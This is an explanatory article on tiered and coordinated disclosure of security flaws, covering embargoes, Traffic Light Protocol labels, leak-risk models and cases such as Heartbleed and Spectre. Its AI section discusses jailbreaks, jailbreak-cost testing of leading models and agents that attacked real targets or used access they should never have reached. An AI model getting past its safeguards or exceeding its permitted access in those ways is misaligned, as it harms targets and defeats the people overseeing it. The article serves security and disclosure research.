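# Tiered Disclosure of Security Incidents and Vulnerabilities Among AI Organisations

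## What is disclosed, to whom and when

Tiered disclosure means telling different groups about the same security flaw or incident at different times or in different detail. The software industry developed it so that the people able to fix a flaw would hear of it before the people likely to exploit it. AI companies now also use it for flaws in their software and models, and for incidents in which a model did something dangerous. Organisations that are told later keep running the flawed system in the meantime, usually without knowing that anything is wrong.

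In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used model-serving library, the software that loads a trained AI model onto a server and passes users' requests to it. Anyone who knows of the flaw can take over the server. On day 0, only the researcher knows of it. On day 2, she tells six companies, including the one that maintains the library, and all six agree to keep the flaw secret until a repaired version is ready. On day 30, they publish the repaired version and a description of the flaw.

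An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy. The notice window is the time between the first tier learning of the flaw and the public learning of it, which is 28 days here. The two are the same length only if nobody leaks the flaw. A leak on day 10 would shorten the notice window to eight days, whatever embargo the six had agreed.

A hospital might also run the same library on its own servers. It is a non-member, meaning that it is exposed to the threat but outside the arrangement that gives advance notice. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which sets standards in this field, defines "exposure" as the time from a flaw's discovery until nobody can exploit it any longer. The six companies might protect their own servers within a week. The hospital's exposure begins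 on the same day as theirs but lasts until its staff install the repair, some time after day 30.

vLLM, an open-source model-serving library, keeps a list of organisations to notify about security flaws in advance. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced the scheme, at first only for distributors of open-source operating systems. One version of the policy lets any organisation that ships or uses the library apply, and the maintainers consider each applicant separately. Those on the list get a private email about the more serious flaws, typically a few days before the repaired version comes out.

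The wider practice behind these lists is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later by agreement. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such agreements since 1988. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, participants repeatedly ask what they should do with what they know, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". FIRST likewise counts a separate disclosure each time someone first tells an unaware party about a flaw, so a single flaw normally involves several. FIRST asks only that the embargo before publication be of reasonable length. Much of the security community works to 90 days, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*.

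### Sharing, reporting and response

The disclosures described so far concern vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit. Organisations also tell one another about incidents, in which someone breached or misused a system or the system acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm.

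Information about all of these travels through different channels, which people in the field often conflate. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), is meant to distinguish them. The FMF is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The brief compares the channels on four dimensions.

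| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the event |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
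| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose that on day 12 of the hypothetical case, intruders use the flaw to get into one of the six companies. Its engineers take servers offline and call in outside investigators, which is incident response. Its lawyers notify a regulator because a statute requires it, which is incident reporting. Its security team voluntarily tells the other five companies how the intruders behaved, hoping for similar help in future, which is information sharing. All three activities can involve tiered disclosure because each informs someone before the public.

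The distinction between mandatory and voluntary reporting matters most for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave these to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers overwhelm regulators with weak signals and make companies wary of raising early warnings. It also cautions against sharing schemes in which speaking candidly to a peer triggers a legal duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, but they come from a body whose members would bear the reporting duties, and a regulator might well prefer more weak signals to fewer warnings. In slides of the same title for a workshop two days later, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

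Its definition of reporting, a formal notice to a government body or other authority, is a little too narrow to cover later developments. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses from companies (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A formal report to an exchange set up by peers still counts here as incident reporting because a defined event triggers it and a law or a membership agreement may require it.

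### Five features of any arrangement

Five features are enough to describe any of these schemes: whom it admits, what it covers, how early it notifies recipients, what they may do with the information, and what they must do in return.

Recipients may be chosen personally, as with the researcher and her six companies, admitted by category, as with vLLM's operating-system distributors, or admitted after someone reviews their application. Disclosure may cover a single flaw or a standing list of subjects, and the lists differ a good deal. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems through which people report AI flaws. Some accepted only vulnerabilities, one accepted only security incidents, and others accepted nearly everything. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Eight of the twelve coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report.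 The level of detail also varies, and a recipient might get a one-line warning, a working demonstration of the attack, or the repair itself.

The parties to an embargo rarely all get the same amount of notice. Under the 90-day convention, the company that must write the fix gets the full 90 days, while its customers may hear in the last few days or on publication.

A company with 28 days' notice could use the warning to protect its own servers, warn its customers, or build a protective product and have it on sale by day 30. The FMF agreement permits only uses that serve safety and security. In return for a warning, recipients must at least stay silent until the agreed date. They may also be asked to contribute fees, staff time, or their own incident reports.

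### Labels and membership bodies

The fourth feature includes how far a recipient may pass information on. The security world commonly indicates this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that the sender puts on a message. FIRST (2022) maintains the current version, which has four labels and a stricter variant of one of them.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
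| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Who may receive a warning depends a good deal on how the label's terms are defined. If the researcher had marked her warning TLP:AMBER, each of the six companies could have alerted its clients on day 2. But FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so a business that only rents a model from one of the six might not qualify. "Organisation", however, can include all the members of an information-sharing body. Under TLP:GREEN, "community" means the cybersecurity and defence community unless the sender defines it otherwise, which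 could leave out an AI start-up with no security staff. A recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows must ask the sender.

None of the labels carries a date, so the sender has to state any embargo as an additional restriction. The labels are also not legally binding. Millar, writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*, counts this as a strength because people in different countries and kinds of organisation can all follow the same marking. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits federal agencies to respect the labels on information that outsiders volunteer, such as a company's amber-labelled warning, except where law or policy conflicts with them.

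The labels suit groups whose members already know one another. Such a group is usually an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which an industry exchanges threat information. In 1998 the US government asked each critical-infrastructure sector to set one up, and the first appeared the following year. The centre for financial services now has more than 5,000 member firms. The ISAO Standards Organization counts 24 organisations in the council that links the American sector centres. It says the services of such bodies include threat and malware analysis, advice on mitigation and recovery, and a place for members to talk. European industries, including energy, finance and transport, also have ISACs, according to *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

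An ISAC differs from the six companies in the invented case mainly because it is permanent. The six companies came together over one flaw and have nothing left to coordinate after day 30. An ISAC's members share what they see week after week, and most of it is too minor for an embargo.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

The flaw in the library was an ordinary software flaw, even though the software served an AI model. The library had one maintainer, anyone could install the repair, and there was a natural date for ending the secrecy. Many flaws at AI companies are of this kind. Flaws in how models behave often lack one or more of these properties.

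A jailbreak is a prompt, or a technique for writing prompts, that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Whether developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. MLCommons, an industry body that builds benchmarks, holds that jailbreaks can be made rarer and less harmful but not prevented completely. Google has described fixing them as long-term, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject Google's description in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They argue that a company can usually close a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples.

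They can point to strong test results, though Gleave also runs FAR.AI, the non-profit that produced those results. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 to cover every field tested. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would probably cost more than $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a class with a known defence.

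The two positions are closer than they sound, because a developer can close a particular jailbreak while the general weakness stays open. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, suggest treating the weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. They also point out that ordinary computing has unfixable cases too, such as Spectre, a family of design flaws in modern processors, so the difference is partly one of frequency. An embargo that lasts "until the fix is ready" has a clear end date for the library, but for a jailbreak someone has to decide how much resistance is enough to end the embargo.

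A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models at once. In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques that got past the safeguards of several AI services. No single maintainer can fix such a flaw for everyone, so each company has to be told. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report do not pass it to others by default, which leaves the finder to contact every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the confidentiality terms of some reward programmes make it unclear whether the finder may do so. As a result, the first tier often consists of one company, although nobody deliberately chose to limit it that way.

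Recipients may have trouble telling whether a warning concerns them. The hospital can check which version of the library it runs, but a behavioural flaw may appear only intermittently, and only with a particular combination of model version, prompt, tools and stored memory, all of which the report would have to specify (*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). Some companies also do not regard the behaviour as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, counted seven that excluded certain attacks because the model was behaving as expected.

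Misconduct by an agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, is even less like the library case. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real targets during tests. When an agent uses access it should never have reached, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." Other organisations can still respond by narrowing what their agents may do or requiring a person to confirm risky steps, but they need an account of the behaviour to do so. Krell expects the most useful accounts to come from near misses, which companies have little reason to publish. An embargo on the library flaw keeps information from attackers who could exploit it, but where an outsider could not easily reproduce an agent's misconduct, secrecy mostly protects the company from embarrassment and lawsuits.

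Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add filters and cut off abusive users, while people can copy and alter published weights without oversight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that once released, such models "cannot be recalled", and that further training can strip out their safeguards. Old copies of ordinary software also survive, but the people running them are usually the ones at risk and have every reason to update. An attacker may keep an old copy of a model because its safeguards fail.

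Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties for flaws like these. In CERT/CC's experience, both make a leak more likely.

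## The argument for telling some organisations first

Leaks matter because the case for tiered disclosure depends on a group keeping a secret for long enough to do some good with it. The argument has four premises:

1. Publishing a flaw arms attackers as well as defenders.
2. The organisations told first can use the time to reduce the harm.
3. The secret will mostly hold until they have done so.
4. Outsiders end up no worse off than if the finder had published at once.

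The last premise needs a separate test, because an embargo could protect its members well and still leave the hospital from the hypothetical case worse off.

### What publication gives attackers

If the researcher had published the flaw in the model-serving library on day 0, the warning would have reached the hospital but also shown intruders where to look. Until a repair existed, the hospital could only have worked around the flaw, perhaps by cutting the server off from the internet. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 discussion on a public security mailing list, argued that private reports let open-source teams work at their own pace, while public ones "add timeline pressure and enable attackers" (quoted in Bachmeyer, 2026).

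How much attackers gain from disclosure depends on what they could have found without it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching is hard, the announcement saves the hacker most of the work.

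AI tools have made software flaws easier to find, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, have changed their rules in response. Their guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, says that anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The guide also asks them not to publish a reproducer, the code or instructions that trigger the bug. Researchers can therefore publish only some of the details, and a description without a working attack gives less skilled intruders much less to work with.

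### Whether recipients can use the time

The company that maintains the library can write the patch. A cloud provider can protect thousands of customers without telling them why. A recipient that can do neither protects only itself, and telling it adds another place where the secret could leak.

Even well-placed recipients may be too busy to act. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects under a 90-day maximum embargo, wrote in the same mailing-list discussion that "our processes are bursting at the seams". Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that an organisation's exposure now depends on the share of known flaws it fixes before a product ships. Organisations sort flaws by the cost of repair, so those left over tend to be expensive ones rooted in the product's design. On this view, a first tier that receives more warnings than it can handle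 gains little protection and accumulates a list of unrepaired flaws that is valuable to a thief.

A vendor may also have time and staff but little reason to hurry, since its customers bear much of the harm. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this case in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A social planner, representing a body such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, so the planner shortens the period to get the patch released sooner. The model assumes that the planner weighs everyone's losses, but in many real embargoes the vendor helps choose the disclosure date.

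### How likely a leak is

Suppose that an arrangement has *m* members, that each has the same chance *p* of leaking the secret during the embargo, and that they leak independently of one another. All of them keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance *c* of at least one leak is therefore

*c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If *p* is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 6 members, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. The group of 200 will probably fail to keep the secret even though each member is as trustworthy as those in the group of 6. Software embargoes have leaked, though real cases rarely allow anyone to estimate *p*.

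### The outsider's comparison

Whether a 22% chance of a leak is acceptable depends on what the hospital would face otherwise. Suppose the repair takes *F* days, and the hospital loses an average of *a* per day while attackers know of the flaw and the hospital does not. A public warning would let the hospital use workarounds that cut the daily loss to a fraction *w* of *a*.

Under immediate publication, attackers and the hospital both know from day 0, so the hospital loses *waF* before the repair arrives. Under an embargo it loses nothing unless someone leaks. If a leak is equally likely on any day, it comes halfway through on average and leaves the hospital exposed for *F*/2 days, so the expected loss is *caF*/2. The embargo is better for the hospital only if

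*c*/2 < *w*

Suppose *F* is 28 days, *a* is $1,000 and *w* is 0.2, meaning workarounds prevent four fifths of the loss. These figures are also illustrative.

| Members | Chance of a leak | Hospital's expected loss, embargo | Hospital's loss, immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | $400 | $5,600 |
| 50 | 22% | $3,100 | $5,600 |
| 200 | 63% | $8,900 | $5,600 |

The embargo passes the test at 50 members and fails at 200, with the threshold at about 100. The formula slightly underestimates exposure for large groups, because the first of several possible leaks tends to come before the halfway point. If each member's leak were equally likely to fall on any day, 200 members would leave the hospital exposed for 37% of the embargo on average, compared with the formula's 32%.

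The value of *w* matters as much as the size of the group. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, the embargo is always better when workarounds prevent less than half of the loss. Two outsiders could reasonably disagree about the same embargo because *w* differs between them. An outsider with a good security team can do a lot with a public warning and has a low *w*. One without such a team may be unable to do anything until the repair arrives, and for that outsider publication mostly helps the attackers.

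The comparison also assumes that a leak reaches attackers but not the hospital. If the leak became public, the hospital could start its workarounds that day, and it would always be better off with the embargo than with publication on day 0. The harm comes from leaks that stay quiet, which members may not notice either.

The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for admitting members. In the example, a 51st member raises the chance of a leak by about 0.4 percentage points, which costs the hospital about $54. If a thousand similar organisations are outside the arrangement, admitting the newcomer costs them about $54,000 in total. Admission is worthwhile overall only if the newcomer can prevent more than $54,000 of harm, to itself or to others. A cloud provider with many customers who use the library might easily prevent that much, while a company that wants the warning only for its own few servers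 might not.

### Changing the assumptions

**Independent rediscovery.** An attacker may find the flaw without a leak. If *r* is the chance that this happens during the embargo, the chance that attackers learn of the flaw becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*m*. In the example, an embargo with 50 members fails once *r* passes about 23%. If *r* is above 40%, the embargo fails even if no member leaks.

Rediscovery now seems common for some software. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees the reports sent to the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that they rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most were correct, and each day's reports included bugs that two people had found separately, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were reporting the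 same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026). By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was complaining that duplicates had made the private list hard to manage, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). Bachmeyer had already concluded that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as publicly known.

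That conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule. The duplicates come from people who report what they find, so they don't measure how many attackers found the same flaws and said nothing. The kernel is also among the most closely examined software, so *r* may be much lower for an obscure library. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, objects that dropping embargoes would not solve the underlying problem, since AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of patching them. In the model's terms, *r* has risen while *F* has stayed roughly the same. A high *r* still weakens the case for a long embargo, because the customary 90 days leave far more time for rediscovery than the few days in which the kernel's duplicates arrive.

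**Members of unequal reliability.** If one of the 50 members has a 25% chance of leaking and the rest keep their 0.5%, that member adds as much risk as 57 ordinary ones. The chance of a leak rises from 22% to 41%, and the embargo fails the hospital's test. A mailing list or web portal that all the members use also concentrates risk, because a single break-in exposes the secret however careful the members are.

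**An embargo can fail the test if it outlasts the repair.** Suppose the repair is ready on day 14, but the members keep the secret until day 28 so that they can finish updating their own systems. If the researcher had published on day 0, the hospital would have lost $200 a day for 14 days, or $2,800. With 50 members, the 28-day embargo costs it $3,100. The result is the same if publication would have pushed a slow vendor to finish in 14 days. Arora and colleagues worried about this kind of vendor delay.

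Members who have already protected themselves lose little when public disclosure is delayed, and they often decide how long the delay lasts. Linux kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready, and their rules let them hold it back for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large-scale rollouts. This period starts when the fix exists, whereas the period set by the separate mailing list for Linux distributors starts with the first message, whether or not anyone has a fix. The kernel developers therefore advise finders not to contact that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

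**A flaw with no repair.** Without a repair, *F* has no end, but under the model the researcher should still publish once the chance that attackers already know reaches *w*. Each day of secrecy brings the hospital an expected loss of *a* multiplied by that chance, and each day after publication brings an expected loss of *wa*. If members leak at the same steady rate as before, the chance reaches *w* after about 208 days with 6 members, 25 days with 50 and 6 days with 200.

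If outsiders cannot block a jailbreak, *w* is close to 1 and secrecy may be justified for a long time. If an agent misbehaves without an attacker causing it, secrecy does not make the accident less likely, so the first premise fails and prompt publication is better for outsiders.

### Why members share and why they hold back

In the model so far, someone always brings the flaw to the group. But a company that discovers a weakness may prefer to fix its own systems and say nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the usual reasons. Sharing may carry legal risks or help a competitor, and news of an attack may hurt sales or the share price. A company that shares also gets no reward, while others can free-ride by using its information and contributing nothing.

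Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyse free-riding with two firms. Firm *i* spends *x_i* on security and would lose *L_i* in a breach. It also benefits from the other firm's spending, to the extent that the other firm shares a proportion *θ_j* of what it learns. Each firm minimises its total expected cost:

*P_i*(*x_i*, *θ_j x_j*) *L_i* + *x_i*

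Here *P_i* is the chance of a breach, which falls as either quantity in the brackets rises. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose that each of two firms would spend $10 million without sharing, and that both must now share half of what they learn. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives the equivalent of $3.3 million from the other, so both are as secure as before while spending a third less.

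Security can also get worse under other assumptions. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, sharing leads a firm to cut its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. Gordon and colleagues prove that enforced sharing always lowers the two firms' combined costs. That total excludes the costs of running the arrangement and any effects on firms outside it, so a hospital that depended on this firm's security could be worse off even if both members gained.

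The result depends on enforcement, because if each firm may choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. A firm gets no direct benefit from what it shares, and the more it shares, the less its partner spends on making discoveries it could share in return. The paper proposes charging each member for the other members' actual losses, less a fixed subsidy. This would make each firm care about the others' security, but whoever ran the scheme would have to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its chance of a breach. The paper also cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after an incident, and about 48% said it notified nobody.

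Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, drop that assumption and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to "leakage costs", since customers may leave if news of its breaches gets out. But it also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. The rival can then raise its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own.

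In this model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger firms share more. So do firms whose products are closer substitutes, because a price war would hurt them more and sharing softens it. On this account, voluntary sharing is promising among a small group of large, direct competitors. A firm that commits first in the model also shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, because it expects the other to follow.

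The hopeful result depends heavily on how customers react. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that, starting from no sharing, the benefit of sharing a little outweighs the leakage costs. If one firm's sharing made customers trust its rival less, neither would share. Where security costs grow with sales, sharing also lowers the rival's costs and makes it a tougher competitor on price, which can bring back free-riding.

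Even in the favourable case, the two firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and fall further short of what would be best for society, because neither counts the full benefit to its rival or to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage firms to coordinate on security. They also want governments to forbid those firms to coordinate on prices, because a sharing body that became a cartel could leave customers worse off.

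## What software embargoes have shown

In real software embargoes, people heard of flaws at different times, often through personal contacts, and sometimes the fix itself revealed the flaw. The model in the previous section instead assumes that every member hears of a flaw on the same day, and that outsiders learn of it only if a member leaks it.

### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker who sent a malformed request could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the site's private encryption key. *Heartbleed disclosure timeline*, by Ben Grubb for the Sydney Morning Herald, reconstructs who learned of the flaw and when.

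| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Google, whose researcher Neel Mehta found the flaw, has a patch and starts protecting its own servers |
| By 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, hears of the flaw and patches |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL project |
| About 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the flaw independently |
| 4 April | Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, patches |
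| 7 April | Red Hat offers details to other operating-system distributors, and OpenSSL publishes later that day |

Telling Cloudflare and Akamai early protected thousands of sites at once. Operating system distributors supply OpenSSL to most servers and could have protected far more, but they had only hours' notice. Huzaifa Sidhpurwala of Red Hat wrote to the distributors' private mailing list early on 7 April, listing the affected versions and offering the details on request. SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux asked in time. Ubuntu and Gentoo asked while he was asleep in India, and the flaw became public before he could answer. Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Cisco and Juniper had no notice.

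OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April. It chose an earlier date after Finland's national cyber security centre passed on Codenomicon's report, because a second discovery made a leak more likely.

Heartbleed seems to have stayed secret until 7 April, since no firm evidence has emerged of earlier attacks. The known harm came afterwards, to organisations outside the first tier. Within about a day, an intruder took some 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. The security firm TrustedSec later said that attackers had exploited Heartbleed in a Juniper device to steal 4.5 million patient records from Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain.

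OpenSSL had no written policy on who should hear about vulnerabilities first. The policy it published that September gave advance notice mainly to operating-system distributors and kept the group small because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It also told recipients not to advertise their early access to win customers. Cloudflare had announced on its blog that its customers were already safe when the news broke.

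### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. Meltdown and Spectre exploited this to let one program read another program's memory, so one customer on a shared cloud server might read another's data.

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown to Intel soon afterwards. Academic groups found the same flaws independently over the following months. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

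The secret got out without any member having to break the embargo. Linux is developed in public, and late in 2017 its developers began merging a large change to the way the kernel handles memory, unusually fast and with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly asked them to exempt AMD's processors from the change, and his reasons pointed to the flaw behind it. *The Register* described the flaw on 2 January. Google published the next day, six days before the embargo was due to end and 216 days after Horn's first report.

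Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been preparing their clouds for months, but smaller providers such as DigitalOcean, Scaleway and Packet had not, and several of them set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. FreeBSD learned of the flaws only in late December. OpenBSD found out when the public did, and its founder, Theo de Raadt, called the process "selective disclosure". Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said later that year that Intel had kept SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical apart for much of the embargo, so each worked on its own fix.

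The coordinators who normally advise everyone else were also left out of the embargo. Intel told a congressional committee that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke. CERT/CC had no advance notice either, and in its first advisory it told people to replace their processors. It soon changed the advice to installing updates.

The embargo was probably still better for small cloud providers than publication in June 2017, when nobody had a fix. They complained that they could have used some of the seven months. Results were also mixed for the embargo's members. On 22 January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its processor updates because they made machines restart unexpectedly.

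In 2019 the Linux kernel developers adopted a separate procedure for hardware flaws. It gives hardware companies a small, named group of developers to contact over an encrypted list. The developers will agree to a memorandum of understanding but refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they expect to bring in any other experts the fix requires. The procedure addresses the separation Kroah-Hartman described. It helps a small cloud provider much less, since the provider still depends on the hardware company's choice of recipients.

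### The linux-distros mailing list

The list on which Sidhpurwala announced Heartbleed had replaced vendor-sec, where distributors used to share details of embargoed flaws. In March 2011 vendor-sec's administrator, Marcus Meissner, announced that an intruder had broken into the server and had probably been reading the messages for weeks. The intruder then returned and destroyed the installation, and the members closed the list.

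Openwall, a security project led by Alexander Peslyak, set up the replacement. It runs one list for Linux distributors, called linux-distros, and a wider one that adds other systems such as FreeBSD. It publishes its admission criteria. An applicant must:

- maintain an operating system with users outside its own organisation;
- show at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public;
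- do more than repackage another distributor's system, unless membership would clearly get fixes to its users sooner;
- take part in the public security community, and find someone there from outside its own organisation to vouch for it;
- handle encrypted email and contribute to the list's work.

The 10-day rule exists because a distributor that takes a month to ship a public fix would gain little from an extra week's notice and would add another possible source of leaks. The hypothetical hospital could never join, but it might benefit from its distributor's membership.

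The list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, though embargoes shorter than seven days are preferred. Members may use what they learn only to prepare fixes for their users. In rare, extreme cases, they may also use it to protect the infrastructure on which those users' security depends, as long as the change reveals as little as possible. Members also take on shared tasks, such as checking that a proposed fix is complete. Once the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must describe it on a public list.

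These rules address two problems that Heartbleed exposed. Reports normally go to the whole list, so a distributor no longer depends on one person being awake. Members also cannot use the warning mainly for themselves. However, the criteria favour established distributors, because a new one must spend a year fixing flaws without advance notice before it can qualify.

### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

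Microsoft started its Active Protections Program in 2008 for companies that make security products, such as antivirus software and intrusion detectors. Members get technical details of flaws before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, so that their products can recognise attacks on customers who have not yet updated. Members must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and companies that sell attack tools cannot join.

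How much notice members get depends on their standing. Entry-level members get 24 hours' notice before patches are released, and more established members get five days. An invited group gets up to 14 days and tests Microsoft's detection guidance, which helps to improve what the other members receive.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised a data packet in the code that he had written for his private report. Microsoft had passed that material to the programme's members. In May it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft could trace the leak partly because the packet was distinctive. A member who passed on only a description of the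 flaw would be much harder to catch.

The 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, were more ambiguous. A researcher demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. According to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, the programme's members had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's earliest evidence of attempted attacks is also from 7 July. The patches were incomplete, and attackers got around them. By late July, the security firm Eye Security had counted more than 400 compromised organisations. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

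The dates suggest a leak from the programme but do not prove one. Attackers could have found the flaw independently after the contest, and anyone could have studied the patches after 8 July. Microsoft has not publicly identified a leaker.

Microsoft restricted access anyway. Bloomberg reported in August that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive working attack code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patches. Chinese rules in force since 2021 give product makers 48 hours to report a flaw to a ministry, so a Chinese member's legal duties could conflict with its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft had moved from punishing one proven leaker to restricting a whole category of members based on risk. This lowers the chance of a leak, but it also delays protection for those firms'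 customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the attacks.

### PHP2Shell, 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They had been there for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026).

The first flaw appears when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP can leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts memory. With the second, a fatal error can leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request may then use. Nearly every request runs the code that contains both flaws.

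The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of the memory-limit flaw to 2024, when a developer was fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to attack it. Each proposed fix risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not choose among them. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, calls this delay "a structural failure".

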